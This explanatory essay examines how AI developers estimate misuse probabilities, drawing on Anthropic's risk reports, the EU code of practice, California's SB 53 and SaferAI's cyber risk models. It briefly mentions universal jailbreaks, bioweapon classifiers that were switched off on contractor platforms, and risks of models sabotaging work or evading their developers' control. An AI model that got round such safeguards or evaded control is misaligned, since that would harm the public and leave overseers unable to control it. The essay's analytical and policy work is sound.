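# Can AI developers' misuse probabilities be made honest and checkable?

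## What is a misuse probability, and what would make one honest and checkable?

A misuse probability is the estimated chance that people use an AI model to cause a specified harm within a specified period. These harms range from fraud and computer break-ins to weapons that could kill thousands. Developers of the most capable models now publish judgements about these probabilities, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to model the most serious risks. The judgement may be a number, a range or only a phrase. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated its models' contribution to catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

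A regulator who receives a statement like that has to decide whether to accept it, demand stronger safeguards or send it back for more evidence. The phrase "very low" is little help with that decision, because one official could fairly take it to mean one chance in a hundred a year and another could take it to mean one in a million. The company that chose the words also holds most of the evidence and earns money from the model.

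### Probability, severity and the risk that was already there

Suppose a regulator is worried about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computer files and demand payment. A developer tells the regulator there is a 10% chance that, within twelve months, criminals will use its model in an attack that shuts down a hospital in the regulator's country for more than a day. (The case and its figures are invented.) The 10% is the misuse probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines misuse as harm that a person does with a model's help, so any damage the model did to hospital systems on its own initiative would be counted separately.

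Severity is the size of the harm if it happens. Suppose nine in ten such attacks cost $10 million, and the tenth spreads across a regional network and costs $200 million. Expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. Here, 9% of $10 million is $0.9 million and 1% of $200 million is $2 million, for a total of $2.9 million a year. The regional attack accounts for more than two thirds of that total, so a developer that overlooked it would badly underestimate expected harm even if its 10% were correct.

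Criminals attacked hospitals before chatbots existed, and the risk that would exist without AI is called the baseline risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate it from historical rates and incident reports, assuming that attackers make little or no use of language models. Suppose the hospital baseline is 18% a year, other companies' models raise the risk to 26%, and the developer's own model raises it to 30%. The marginal risk is what the developer's model adds to the danger that other available models and tools already pose, which here is four percentage points. It is smaller than the 10% misuse probability because some of the criminals who use this model would otherwise have succeeded with a rival's.

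Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" for everything that language models add to the baseline, which is twelve points in the hospital case. A regulator could easily compare a four in one filing with a twelve in another without noticing that they measure different things. Worse, if five companies sell interchangeable models, withdrawing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero however high the total climbs. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own marginal contribution is limited. Its February rating covered both the risk the company itself added and the risk in a world where every developer had similar models and practices.

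Uplift is the increase in an attacker's ability, reach or success that the model provides. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides it into a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and access to richer or better-defended victims. Researchers can measure some of this in a controlled trial. Anthropic reported one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on a specialist rubric, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant still made critical errors. The ratio measures help with a written plan, and much more argument is needed to get from it to the probability of an attack.

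### What an estimate has to fix

A misuse probability of ten per cent is meaningful only if the developer specifies the event, the period, the population of attackers and which safeguards are working.

The period is the easiest part to abuse. If the hospital risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, 10% a year is also 0.9% a month and 65% over ten years. A developer could pick whichever of these true figures gave the impression it wanted. Aviation rules specify the period. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years.

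The event must also be defined precisely. "Serious disruption to a hospital" would let the developer decide afterwards whether a particular disruption was serious enough to count, and "with the model's help" might or might not include a criminal who used the model to translate the ransom note. Attempts are also a different event from harms. Anthropic (2026) described malicious operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, scams and biological misuse. A count of disrupted operations gives some idea of who is attempting misuse, but much less of how often anyone succeeds.

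An estimate about lone amateurs does not carry over to a funded team. Anthropic judged the two separately in its February report, and both the event it considered and the rating it gave were different. It rated moderately resourced groups developing novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

The assumed safeguards matter just as much, as a revision by Anthropic shows. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 it disclosed that these classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company later searched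 the conversations with one of its own models, and staff who read the transcripts that remained suspicious found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The estimate was revised because a condition behind it had been false all along, not because a new kind of attacker or a more capable model had appeared. If the February report had listed "classifiers active for every outside user" among its assumptions, an employee or an auditor could have tested that specific claim.

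### Four properties that come apart

An estimate is honest if the stated number is what the developer believes. It is calibrated if the developer's stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about one time in ten. It is checkable if others can test it, and contestable if others can dispute a particular input and force a reply. An estimate can have any one of these properties without the other three.

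Honesty is the least demanding requirement. The hospital developer might sincerely believe its 1% estimate because it overlooked half the criminal groups at work. It might also define the harm vaguely and keep its reasoning private. Its sincerity would not protect the regulator in that case. Similarly, nothing in The Next Web's account suggests that Anthropic disbelieved its February rating; the company did not know about the gap.

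Probabilities can be calibrated without being honest or checkable, though an example has to be somewhat contrived. Suppose a developer privately believes the probability of an attack is 2%, but has heard that the industry average is 10% and copies that figure into every confidential filing to avoid questions. If attacks follow one filing in ten, the record is perfectly calibrated, even though the developer never believed the 10% figure. Outsiders can't test or dispute it because they never see the filings.

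To be checkable, an estimate needs an outcome that people outside the company can observe. "A 1% chance that the national register records such an attack by 31 December" would be checkable even if the developer believed the chance was 10%, had a poor record and gave no reasons. Anthropic's documents contain a good example of a checkable component, a prediction about universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole range of questions. The company predicted that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most 10–20% of days. In February it reported that it knew of none in the previous six months or more. It counts a jailbreak as publicly known if an ordinary internet search finds it, so an outsider could repeat at least part of the check. Outsiders have no comparable way to test the overall rating of "very low but not negligible",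 which rests partly on that prediction.

Reviewers can contest a misuse probability only if the developer shows the inputs behind it. Murray and colleagues tested this with a cybersecurity specialist who was reviewing twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario. They had secretly altered three of them and rewritten the supporting reasons to match, and he objected to all three. For one step, getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines, the researchers had raised the estimate from 50% to 85%, and he suggested about 60%. The test had only one reviewer, who knew in advance that some values might be false, and two of his objections were mild ("a little high"). But it shows that a specialist can catch a bad input when he can see it, which he could not have done from the final product of the twelve numbers alone.

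Developers are most likely to omit the duty to reply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of "very low". That rating was for the risk from AI that automates research, a different danger from misuse, but it is the same type of rating. Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers are to state where they disagree with key claims and why, but the policy's rules on external review do not require the company to answer.

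Even a full exchange of objections and replies would not supply the other properties. A developer could publish every input and answer every critic, and still have chosen the inputs to reach a total it does not believe. The total could also be for an event that nobody will ever be able to count, such as "attacks to which the model contributed".

### Calibration and the Brier score

The standard score for a record of probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to be one that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not improve by "playing the system". The modern Brier score is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

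Take an event that happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says 10% scores

0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.1)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.090

on average. One who always says 1% scores

0.1 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.9 × (0.01)² ≈ 0.098.

The result is general. If the true frequency is q and the forecaster always says p, the average score works out as q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule: the best expected score comes from stating the true belief. (Brier's original version counted the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and would double both figures above.)

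Sincere professionals can still give very inaccurate probabilities. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and when the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time. They could correct this by adjusting their scale because they had a record of their forecasts and the outcomes.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful, as Brier also pointed out. If half of all models carry a 2% hospital risk and half carry 18%, a developer that files 10% for every model is calibrated and scores 0.090. A developer that can tell the two kinds apart and files 2% or 18% accordingly scores about 0.084, and only its forecasts show the regulator which models are riskier.

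The score also needs many resolved cases. If the true chance of an attack is 10% a year, then in a year without one, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, so the understated forecast gets the better score in about nine years out of ten. This problem grows as events get rarer.

This arithmetic requires numbers rather than words. Murray and colleagues observe that a prediction of a "significant" increase is much harder to falsify than a prediction of a tenfold one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds the same fault in a developer that set its danger threshold at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. But in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. *Harmonizing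 AI Safety Thresholds* tried to derive numerical limits but found the biological evidence too weak to support one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established standards allow words, numbers or something in between. Where evidence is poor, a wide range seems better, because a range such as "between 0.1% and 5% a year" conveys the uncertainty and can still turn out wrong.

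### Chance and ignorance

Two developers might both file 10% for the hospital attack and mean different things. The first bases its figure on a hundred comparable years, ten of which had attacks. The second has almost no data. It thinks the yearly risk is 19% if criminals can get past a particular defence and 1% if they can't, and it considers the two cases equally likely, so its overall estimate is 10%.

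The first developer's uncertainty comes from chance (specialists call it aleatory), because it knows the rate of attacks fairly well but can't predict which years will have one. The second developer's uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance (epistemic), which more research could reduce. Both put the chance of an attack in the coming year at 10%, but over ten years the first estimate implies a 65% chance of at least one attack and the second about 49%. If an attack happens in the first year, the first developer has little reason to change its estimate, while the second should raise its own from 10% to about 18%, because an attack is nineteen times as likely if the defence has failed as if it has held.

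Most of the uncertainty about AI misuse comes from ignorance. Touzet and colleagues attribute this ignorance to the short historical record, outsiders' lack of access, and the fact that developers train models instead of designing them part by part. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure of attackers' skills, that experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory knowledge matters, and that its tests used safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

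When Murray and colleagues ask experts for a lowest, highest and best guess, the resulting range shows how unsure the experts are about an average, but not how widely the harm varies around it. The researchers expect their totals to be too low where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

A regulator cannot tell from a change in a one-word rating whether the danger has grown or the developer has become less sure of it. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that models act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. But The Next Web noted that the company also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that it had made the change to reflect uncertainty.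 A published range could have shown this by keeping the same middle and raising the upper end.

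## What must developers estimate by law, and what do they publish?

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, the same two quantities used in the hospital calculation. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms to health, safety or society that come with frontier capabilities. The Act gives little detail on how to do the assessment. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies that detail in numbered measures on safety and security.

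Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and persuade the Commission by other means that it does. Signatories can show compliance more easily, but following the code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

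The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they also urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, since it needs people to read what the companies submit. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026.

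### An estimate in words or in numbers

The central duty, in Measure 3.4, is that signatories "will estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk. Their methods must be at least state of the art, but they may report the result in almost any form. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high", and a pair of ranges, one in per cent and one in euros.

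The developer in the hospital example could therefore comply by filing the word "moderate". It could also file a yearly probability of 5–15% and damage of €10–200 million (invented figures again). From the second filing, an official could calculate that expected harm is between €0.5 million a year (5% of €10 million) and €30 million a year (15% of €200 million). The top of that range is sixty times the bottom, but the official could still compare the range with a limit or with another company's filing.

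The words "state of the art" might eventually make the one-word answer harder to defend. If step-by-step models like the one Murray and colleagues built become normal practice in the industry, an official could argue that a developer who files "moderate" is not using the best available method. The developer would reply that the code lists "moderate" as an acceptable example, and that a sophisticated method can produce a one-word result. Under the present text, the developer has the better argument. The official's best option would be to ask for the working behind the word, since the code entitles the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the filings, to see it.

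### Forecasting the next risk tier

Many systemic risk estimates will never be checked against a clear outcome, because the harm is rare or because nobody can establish what part the model played. But the forecast called for under Measure 1.1(2)(c) should be checkable within a few years.

Under the code, a developer divides each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. It has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts that it produces with other developers.

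Suppose that in January a developer puts the chance of crossing its next biological tier at 30% by the end of June and 60% by the end of December. It crosses the tier in September. The June forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and the December forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Ten companies forecasting four risks at two dates would give the AI Office eighty forecasts to score, about as many as the 85 rain forecasts in Brier's table. They would provide less evidence than eighty independent forecasts, because the companies' models tend to improve together and one surprising year could make every company wrong at once.

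A good record on these forecasts would show that a developer can predict what its models will be able to do. It would be weaker evidence that the developer can predict misuse, because misuse also depends on how many criminals seek the model's help, which the developer may not know.

The developer also defines the tier and can change the definition. Anthropic did something similar with a threshold in its voluntary policy. In February 2026 the threshold for novel weapons covered AI systems able to "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. By August it covered systems that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic acknowledged its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant actors but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold. It might well have reached a different conclusion under the old wording.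 Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but anyone who forecast in March when the company would cross the threshold could no longer tell in August whether the forecast was right.

The code partly remedies this by requiring a changelog that describes how and why the developer changed its framework (Measure 1.3). The AI Office can then at least find the old wording and score the old forecast against it.

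### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 covers how a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer writes and must justify its own criteria. It has to define its risk tiers by capability, and may add risk estimates. The developer must therefore take its probability estimate into account, but the limit it commits to can depend only on what the model can do, so it could raise its estimate of the probability of misuse from 1% to 5% without crossing that limit.

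The developer also has to leave a safety margin. The code, by Samwald and colleagues, lists several sources of error that the margin should cover. The model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may not have drawn out everything it can do, and attackers may get round a safeguard or somebody may switch it off. The list also includes the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the closest the code comes to requiring calibration.

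As an invented example, suppose a developer treats 1% a year as the limit, and its earlier estimates have been too low by a factor of three on average. A new estimate of 0.5% should then fail, because three times 0.5% is 1.5%. The developer would need an estimate of about 0.33% or less.

This arithmetic is impossible if the developer filed a word instead of a number, as Measure 3.4 allows, because "low" can't be multiplied by three. The code also has no rule for how many levels a developer should add after a bad record. Moving every rating up one level might be reasonable, but that would be a very different correction on a three-level scale than on a five-level one.

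A company may also have no record of past assessments. Historical accuracy appears in the measure only as an example, so such a company could say that it had nothing to consider. Anthropic can no longer say this, because it retrospectively changed its February 2026 rating after finding that some classifiers had been off. That is one recorded case of an assessment that was, by the company's own account, too low.

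### The Model Report

Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Measures 7.2 and 7.3 govern the parts of the report most relevant to a misuse probability.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins. The developer must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. If the justification assumes that classifiers are running for every outside user, the case where they are not would belong on this list. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

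Measure 7.3 covers the working. The developer has to supply:

- its assumptions about how people will use the model, and its uncertainties about them
- the results of its risk modelling, and its risk estimates with reasons
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test

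The comparison in the third item is useful even when both ratings are words rather than numbers. If a developer rates a risk "low" with safeguards and "high" without them, the official knows that the low rating depends on the safeguards and can use the available time to examine them. The random samples in the fourth item make it harder for a developer to choose flattering examples. Five samples would probably miss a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, but the AI Office can ask for more.

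Under Measure 7.4, the developer also attaches any available reports from its external evaluators. A critical review would therefore reach the regulator along with the developer's own case, if confidentiality rules allow it.

All this means officials can challenge an estimate fairly easily. It helps academics, rival companies and other outsiders much less, because the AI Office receives the material under the Act's confidentiality rules, so they would usually not know the inputs.

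The AI Office and the companies in the Signatory Taskforce discuss how to apply the measures. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a meeting on 17 July, about two weeks before enforcement began. The office presented ways to supplement pre-release tests with evidence of how people use a model, which developers could compare with their estimates. CADE's account contains nothing about the shared forecasts that Measure 1.1 permits.

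The same meeting dealt with "marginal-risk" clauses, which allow a developer to consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office said that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Under Anthropic's policy, if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk report. An earlier version of the policy committed the company to keeping its own models' absolute risk at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace.

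### American thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) depends mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. New York and Illinois have since produced similar frameworks. The report describes the level of detail required in each company's framework as one of the choices California still has to make. That choice matters here because government bodies can only verify claims that are specific enough to check.

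SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The invented hospital attack would fall well short of the financial threshold even in its $200 million regional form, though it could still qualify if enough patients died. The statute is much vaguer about probability than about severity, and a lawyer could probably defend either 1% or 0.01% as the point at which a risk becomes material.

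Anthropic has proposed similar thresholds for a federal law. Politico obtained a confidential draft of its bill in October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the model had the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

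Evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not affect their independence. If they found a risk of this kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

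TechSpot gives no probability threshold for the judge to apply. The threshold could matter more than the number of deaths. Many capable models could conceivably contribute to a billion dollars of damage, because a large cyberattack can cost that much and an attacker might use any of them to write part of the code. The two sides would therefore argue in court about how likely the damage was, and both would need estimates. A developer could prepare its case around a threshold of 20% and learn only in court that the judge considers 2% enough.

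The bill follows a June 2026 policy framework in which Anthropic (2026) called the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "young" and said it was more confident about some of its proposals than others. In its own scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether that case is adequate. But the standard this policy recommends for the whole industry has the same gap as the legislation. Developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm, but the policy does not say how much more likely is significant.

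### What Anthropic rates

Anthropic's public Risk Reports are separate from the confidential filings that European law requires, and the company says explicitly that they are not meant to satisfy every regulation. The February 2026 report covers four dangers: sabotage by Anthropic's models, automated research, misuse involving known chemical and biological weapons, and misuse involving novel ones. Anthropic rated both sabotage and misuse involving known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated automated research "very low", the rating that METR found inadequately supported.

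Misuse for cyberattacks is not among the four, although the code's list of compulsory risks and Anthropic's draft bill both include it. Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, do contain cyber results. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. From that comparison alone, a ransomware investigator couldn't work out how the number of attacks would change.

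In the February report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and it handles California's definition in separate documents. Among known weapons, it gives priority to biological agents that could cause a pandemic, partly because it thinks chemical attacks would have to be numerous to reach a comparable scale. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would pass California's threshold. Anthropic's "very low" mainly referred to far larger harms, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe as California defines it.

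Anthropic based its rating for known weapons on two arguments. It argued that its weaker models contribute little risk because they could not help an attacker much even with full access. For the stronger models, it relied on safeguards. The company reasoned that building a biological weapon takes a non-expert months and would probably require dozens of questions over that time, so an attacker needs a way to defeat the safeguards that works repeatedly and still produces useful answers.

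The weapon-planning trial with Claude Opus 4 gave a ratio of 2.53, and the model would need the stronger set of safeguards if the ratio was above 2.8. The score of the group with Claude had a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0, so the trial could not show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, since it could no longer rule out the need for them. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report, because it reserves these expensive trials for less capable models whose status is in doubt.

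Anthropic also gives numbers for severity, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. But it attaches no probability to "very low but not negligible" where it states and explains that rating, and its Responsible Scaling Policy has no scale for converting the words into numbers.

Anthropic uses the same words to rate the danger of misaligned models, and there they have proved rather imprecise. In April 2026 it rated the risk from a model called Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models, so the risk had risen without changing category. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had described the risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". A percentage could have been mistyped too, but a careful reader could have compared the figure with the evidence and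 guessed which version was wrong.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their public frameworks around capability, meaning what a model could help someone do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has "High" and "Critical" levels, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels". Like the tiers in the European code, these levels help a company decide when to add safeguards. A model can reach one of them whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in a million.

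### Anthropic's numbers for novel weapons

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic estimated the risk of one kind of misuse, involving novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gives each well-resourced threat actor a 1–10% chance of attempting to develop such a weapon and each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, it puts the chance that someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5–20% per decade.

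Multiplying the low ends gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005,

or 1 in 200,000 for each actor. Multiplying the high ends gives

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. According to thezvi, the report treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Those are exactly ten times the per-actor results, so both totals are what the three steps would give for ten threat actors. thezvi asks how many actors there are supposed to be, and the question is a good one, because with thirty of them the high estimate would be about 6% per decade instead of 2%.

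A probability of 1 in 50 is 400 times as high as one of 1 in 20,000. If the harm were only as large as the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, the higher probability would mean an expected loss of about $32 billion a year and the lower one about $80 million. An official might reasonably demand very different safeguards for these two losses. The August summary of biological risk, as thezvi reports it, described the risk as low but not negligible.

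Once the inputs were public, thezvi could dispute them one at a time. Given the historical record, he thought 1–10% was too low for attempts by large states that expected to succeed. He thought 5–20% was much too low for eventual use, especially by accident. He also said people should distrust any argument that makes an event look unlikely by splitting it into several unlikely steps. Anthropic considered each step plausible but unlikely, and the whole sequence highly unlikely.

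Even these figures do not define "low", because they give the chance that the catastrophe happens at all, while the published rating is supposed to describe what AI models contribute to it. Suppose the chance were 2% per decade with Claude available. Claude's contribution would be 0.1 percentage points if the chance without it were 1.9%, and 1.5 points if the chance without it were 0.5%, but the three multiplied ranges would look the same in both cases. After working through the whole report, thezvi concluded that "very low", "low" and "medium" had no strict definition.

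## How is a misuse probability built from parts?

Other researchers build misuse estimates much as Anthropic built its figures for novel weapons, by multiplying the chances of successive steps. They do so because there are too few past catastrophes to count and few people could say how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is if asked outright. Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, have published one of the more detailed methods. For misuse, they calculate the expected harm in a year as

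number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × harm per success.

The hospital example, still with invented figures, shows how this works. Without AI, five criminal groups each try 20 times a year to shut down a hospital. An attempt succeeds only if the group breaks in (10% likely), gets from there to the main systems (20%) and locks enough of them to close the hospital for more than a day (10%). Multiplying these probabilities gives each attempt a 0.2% chance of success. With the same costs as before, the average successful attack does $29 million of damage.

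AI then makes three modest changes. A sixth group joins, each group makes 24 attempts a year, and the chance of breaking in rises from 10% to 12.5%, which raises the chance of success to 0.25%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Expected successes per year | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Harm per success | $29 million | $29 million |
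| Expected harm per year | $5.8 million | $10.4 million |
| Chance of at least one success | 18% | 30% |

No factor rose by more than a quarter, but expected harm rose by 80%. The last row gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Without AI there are 100 attempts, each with a 99.8% chance of failing, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.998^100, or about 82%, and the chance of at least one success is about 18%. This is the number people usually want for an epidemic, but it is useless for a common crime, because somebody is certain to succeed every year and only the expected harm can show a change.

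### The six steps

Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios. In cyber offence, standard lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, so the researchers keep a few that are plausible, common in past records and likely to get worse with AI. Second, they divide each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into the stages of an attack. They take these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and stealing data. They include an objective in the model only if failing at it would end the attack. Third, they estimate the baseline value of every factor.

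Fourth, the researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as a measurable sign of what an AI system can do. Red-team tests and controlled trials would also work, but they are expensive and their results apply to one system, which is soon out of date. Incident reports are still too scarce. Fifth, specialists estimate each factor on the assumption that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one the AI can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

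The sixth step combines these judgements by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from a specialist's range, multiplies the values and records the result. One draw in the hospital case might be four groups, 31 attempts each, a 0.3% chance of success and $25 million per attack, for a total of $9.3 million. After many thousands of draws, the researchers have a range of totals. If 5% of the totals exceed $30 million, the specialists' judgements imply a 5% chance that the average yearly harm is above $30 million. Each draw takes all its values from the same specialist, so a specialist who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals, which would be lost if each factor were averaged across specialists first.

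### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), SaferAI researchers and outside specialists applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateurs redirecting invoices to state hackers stealing missile designs. The researchers published the full working for one baseline, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees.

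The estimate of the number of criminal groups starts from about 700 "affiliates", who use ransomware supplied by a larger operation and share the ransom with it. It assumes that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups targeted firms of this size, that 40% of the groups targeting such firms both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the groups doing both got in through a flaw in a public-facing application or device. That makes about nine groups, which was rounded to ten. The 700 is itself a guess, based largely on the size of one operation, LockBit, at its peak. The estimate's plausible range for the true number of groups is 1 to 40.

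They put attempts at 200 per group per year and the cost of a success at about $0.8 million. The chance of success is the product of nine stages, from 50% for getting malicious code to run up to 90% for collecting the victim's data, and comes to 6.4%. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To account for AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers matched each factor to the benchmark that seemed closer. They matched breaking in to BountyBench, which is reasonable. They matched ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, though they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

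The specialists' question assumes that an AI system solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it, but real systems fail some easier tasks and solve some harder ones. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in the researchers' ordering from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting from 1 that adds up to no more than 113. That run is 1 to 14, which adds up to 105. The model therefore treats the system as able to solve only the fourteen easiest tasks, though it had solved just two of those and three harder ones.

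Expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose most for amateur phishing. But the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so seven out of nine is not the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse. Human specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, small-firm ransomware. A language model playing five different specialists estimated it for the other eight. Where both gave estimates, the increase estimated by the humans could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

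The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large firms, where expected harm fell. The simulated specialists' explanation was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from how the averages were calculated. For quantities such as the number of groups, the researchers calculate the average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose, using invented figures, that the baseline values are 1, 10 and 40, giving an average of 13.5. A simulated specialist then raises the most likely value slightly to account for AI and answers 8, 11 and 14, giving an average of 11. The average falls even though the most likely value has risen, purely because the second range is narrower. The researchers noticed that their simulated specialists often narrowed ranges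 in this way.

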